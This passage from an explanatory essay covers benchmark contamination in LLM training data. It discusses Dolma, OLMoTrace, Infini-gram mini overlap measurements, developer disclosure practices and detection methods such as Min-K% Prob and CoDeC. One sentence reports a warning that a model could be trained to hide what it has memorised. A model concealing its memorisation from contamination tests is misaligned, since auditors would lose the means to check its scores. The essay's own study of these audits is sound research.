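Dodge then helped build Dolma (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), a corpus of three trillion tokens from web pages, code, Reddit posts, scientific papers, public-domain books and encyclopedia articles. The team followed what they knew of other developers' recipes, so that experiments on Dolma might also help explain models whose data is secret. Ai2 trained its first OLMo models on Dolma, so outsiders checking an OLMo score can search the text the model was trained on.

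*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), with Dodge as last author, added a tool that highlights passages in an OLMo model's answer that also occur word for word in its training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, that data comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The search is fast because the team sorted every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. The tool extends each match as far as it will go, keeps the long ones made of uncommon words (about 23 for a typical answer), and retrieves up to ten documents for each, all in about 4.5 seconds.

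OLMoTrace starts from a model's output, whereas WIMBD starts from test items, so a match in OLMoTrace is not in itself evidence of contamination. In one example, OLMo solved a problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. OLMoTrace found one step of the calculation, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, in the data from the last stage of training. Many exercises use that step, so its presence doesn't show that the problem leaked. Liu and colleagues also warn against assuming that a matching document caused the answer.

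Small changes to the text can defeat this kind of matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token snippets, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top.

### Test questions in Dolma

Dolma is a good test of what openness achieves because its makers knew about contamination and still published a corpus containing several complete test sets.

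The team had filtered it for only one kind of test, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text. Ai2's collection of texts for perplexity tests is called Paloma. The filter flagged any paragraph of more than 13 tokens that also appeared in Paloma. Before training a small OLMo model, the team dropped every document with a flagged paragraph, which removed at most 0.02% of documents.

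The filter had no list of question-and-answer tests to compare against, so those tests stayed in. When Soldaini and colleagues searched Dolma with WIMBD, they found six complete test sets, including COPA and the Winograd Schema Challenge. They also found over 90% of HumanEval, WiC, SNLI and e-SNLI. These ten sets amount to about seven different tests because some share material. For example, SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, and e-SNLI adds written explanations to the same sentences.

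Many of the copies came from public code repositories on GitHub. The C4 audit had described this upload route but found no case of it.

Adding the missing tests to the filter would probably still have missed some contamination. The filter compares whole lines of text, and a row in a test file often has a label or an ID number next to the sentence, so the row wouldn't match a line containing only the sentence. Many lines of HumanEval's code are also shorter than the filter's 13-token minimum.

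Soldaini and colleagues responded by leaving the affected benchmarks out of their own evaluations. Openness exposed the leak, but anyone else who trains a model on that version of Dolma and tests it on HumanEval will still get a score that is hard to trust, and may not know it without reading the paper's appendix.

### What public web text shows about closed models

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched open text on a larger scale in *Infini-gram mini*, a project without Dodge. They indexed 46 terabytes, covering The Pile, a filtered web corpus called DCLM-baseline, and three Common Crawl releases from early 2025. Their index is 44% of the size of the text, while the search engine behind WIMBD needs about twice the size of the text. The tradeoff is that their system is slow to find documents that contain two given strings, so it is poorly suited to WIMBD's test.

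Xu and colleagues instead cut each test question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, with a new piece starting at each word. They then calculated the share of pieces that occur anywhere in the corpus:

η = (1/|S|) Σ 1[count(s) > 0], summed over all pieces s in S

Here S is the set of pieces, |S| is its size, and count(s) is how many times piece s occurs in the corpus. The term 1[count(s) > 0] equals 1 if the piece occurs at least once and 0 otherwise. A question is "clean" if η is below 20%, "suspicious" from 20% up to 80%, and "dirty" at 80% or above. For example, if a question has 40 pieces and the corpus contains 34 of them, η is 85% and the question is dirty, even if the pieces come from different pages.

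The team found notable contamination in 12 of 24 benchmarks by this measure. The highest rate was 40.1%, for SQuAD in DCLM-baseline. SQuAD tests reading comprehension on Wikipedia passages, and the team searched for the passages, so this figure probably reflects copies of Wikipedia more than copies of the test. The 27.7% for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, is more worrying because it reflects copies of the questions themselves.

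The team also checked whether the corpora contained the answers, which WIMBD had not done. They used a language model to sort the dirty items. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of these items appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, compared with 58% in a crawl from January 2025.

These counts show what a developer could have collected, but not what any closed developer used. Rates can vary widely between crawls, so an outsider can't tell which figure applies without knowing which releases a developer used and what it filtered out.

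A low contamination rate in public crawls doesn't guarantee a low rate in a closed model's training data either. HumanEval's rate never exceeds 0.6% in the eight corpora on the Infini-gram mini page, yet Dolma contains over 90% of the test, probably because Dolma includes GitHub files. A closed developer that trains on GitHub code may have the whole test in its data. Zhang and colleagues point out that when researchers evaluate a commercial model, the company may store the test questions and train a later model on them, which no crawl would reveal.

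### Why developers withhold their data

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for not describing how it built the dataset. Competition is an understandable reason to hide a corpus from rivals, but a weaker one for withholding overlap figures, which reveal little about how the developer made the corpus.

Publishing training data raises privacy and copyright problems, as Ai2's own releases show. Dodge and colleagues acknowledged that C4 probably contains personal information and copyrighted text, and left measuring or removing it to later work. *What's In My Big Data?* later estimated that C4 contains 7.6 million email addresses and 19.7 million phone numbers. It also notes that a model can reproduce such details even if its training data stays private. But publication does make personal text easier to find, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge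 the same problem with OLMoTrace.

Dolma's makers were more careful, masking email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in web pages and removing any page with six or more. They also left out Books3, a collection of books that has been the subject of lawsuits over AI training, although LLaMA's developers had used it. Such choices make an open corpus safer to publish but less like the data used to train closed models, so findings about one may not apply to the other.

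These objections apply mainly to publishing the text. They are much weaker against letting an independent auditor search it privately, which could reveal the same leaks. The argument for open data therefore shows that outsiders need access to the text, and public release is only one way to provide it.

### Overlap figures from developers

Zhang and colleagues examined what 30 developers had disclosed about their main models. Nine had given enough information for outsiders to judge overlap. Four of these (Ai2, EleutherAI, Together AI and BigCode) had released their training data. The other five (OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Apple and Writer) had published overlap figures or described how they filtered the data. The survey covers only models with results from before September 2024, and practices may have changed since.

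The standard for passing was low because the survey did not judge the quality of the developers' methods. OpenAI had published overlap figures for six of the eight public tests on which it reported GPT-4's scores, and Alibaba had done so for eight of 14. GPT-4 passed even though the paper's first example of a doubtful claim of no contamination concerns the model's Codeforces results.

Developers also measure overlap in different ways. For GPT-4, OpenAI took three random 50-character pieces of each test item and flagged the item if any of them occurred in the training data. Others look for shared runs of 8 or 13 tokens. Even when two developers look for runs of the same length, they can report different numbers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a 12-word sentence that shares three of its ten three-word runs with a corpus. The overlap is 100% if one match counts the whole sentence,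 30% as a share of runs, and 58% as a share of words, because the three runs cover seven of the 12 words.

They propose a procedure that would make the figures comparable and keep the data private:

1. An outside group publishes the tests and a program that finds shared 13-token runs.
2. The developer runs the program on its training data and returns an overlap score for each test item.
3. The outside group combines the scores and publishes the totals.

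Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest in the idea, but it did not spread, which the researchers attributed to a lack of incentives. Direct requests were more successful, and Writer, Alibaba and Apple all disclosed more after the team contacted them.

Under this procedure, readers still have to trust that the developer searched all its data, including data from later training stages. The figures also cover only the kind of match the program looks for. Open data lets outsiders try methods the developer didn't use, which is how researchers came across the ZebraLogic copies in Olmo 3's data.

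### Detecting leaks from a model's output

Researchers who can't see the training data can look for signs that a model has memorised a test. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 50 detection techniques, including some that search known training data.

One popular method, Min-K% Prob, takes the least probable tokens in a test item according to the model, usually the bottom 20%, and averages their log probabilities. Unfamiliar text tends to contain a few tokens with very low probability under the model, so a high average suggests that the text was in the training data.

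Another method compares the probability a model assigns to a test set in its published order with the probability it assigns after the questions are shuffled. The published order should not be more probable unless the model's training data included the file. This method can catch a copied file, but it would miss questions that leaked separately through blogs or quizzes.

These methods are often unreliable. A common measure is AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a text from the training data than to one from outside it. Guessing gives 50%. Ravaut and colleagues report that a range of methods scored below 60% on the Pythia models. One reason is that developers usually train only once on a very large corpus, which leaves little trace of any single text. Some methods had seemed to do better because the unseen texts were newer than the training texts. A simple program that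 counts words can tell the two apart without using the language model.

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) reports far better results for whole datasets. Its method, CoDeC, measures a model's confidence in an item's text, first alone and then with another item from the same dataset placed before it. The added item usually raises confidence if the dataset is new to the model, but can lower it by disrupting recall if the model has memorised the dataset. The dataset's score is the percentage of items for which confidence falls. Across 13 models with known training data, CoDeC had an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 76% to 90% for three older methods.

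That figure may overstate how well CoDeC works. The unseen data came from after each model's training, so differences in age and subject may explain part of the result. In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, the researchers trained four models further on a chosen dataset, and the dataset's score rose above 90%. But the models were heavily exposed to that dataset, so the result doesn't show that CoDeC would detect a benchmark that appears once among trillions of tokens.

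A high CoDeC score doesn't prove a leak either, because training on similar material also raises it. A model trained further on some MMLU questions also had high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions that were not in the training data. Zawalski and colleagues advise treating scores above 80% as a warning and comparing several models on the same dataset.

Outsiders often can't run these tests on the models that interest them most. CoDeC and Min-K% Prob both need token probabilities, and most closed models return only text. Zhang and colleagues warn that a developer could also train a model to avoid revealing what it has memorised. The tests depend partly on open data too, because researchers can best measure a test's accuracy on models whose training data they know.

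### Fresh and private tests

If a test is newer than a model's training data, nobody has to search the data for copies of it. The C4 audit favoured benchmarks that keep getting new questions, so Dodge has never treated open data as the only remedy. LiveCodeBench, which collects new programming problems over time, has a contamination rate of 0% in all eight corpora on the Infini-gram mini page.

New test questions tend to end up in later crawls, however. The Pile, which is older than GSM8K, contains none of GSM8K's problems, but one of the 2025 crawls contains most of them. Test makers therefore have to keep producing questions, which is expensive and makes it hard to compare scores from different years. Lower scores on newer questions are also only weak evidence that the old ones had leaked. Ravaut and colleagues cite research in which models sometimes did better on programming problems that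 appeared after their training than on earlier ones.

Keeping a test private slows its spread, but readers then have to trust the organisation that holds it. Testing a closed model also usually means sending the questions to its developer's computers, which could leak the test.

Some makers of public tests add a canary string, a unique code that developers can search for to filter out text containing the test. This works only if every copy includes the code, and people who quote a single question in a blog or quiz will usually leave it out.
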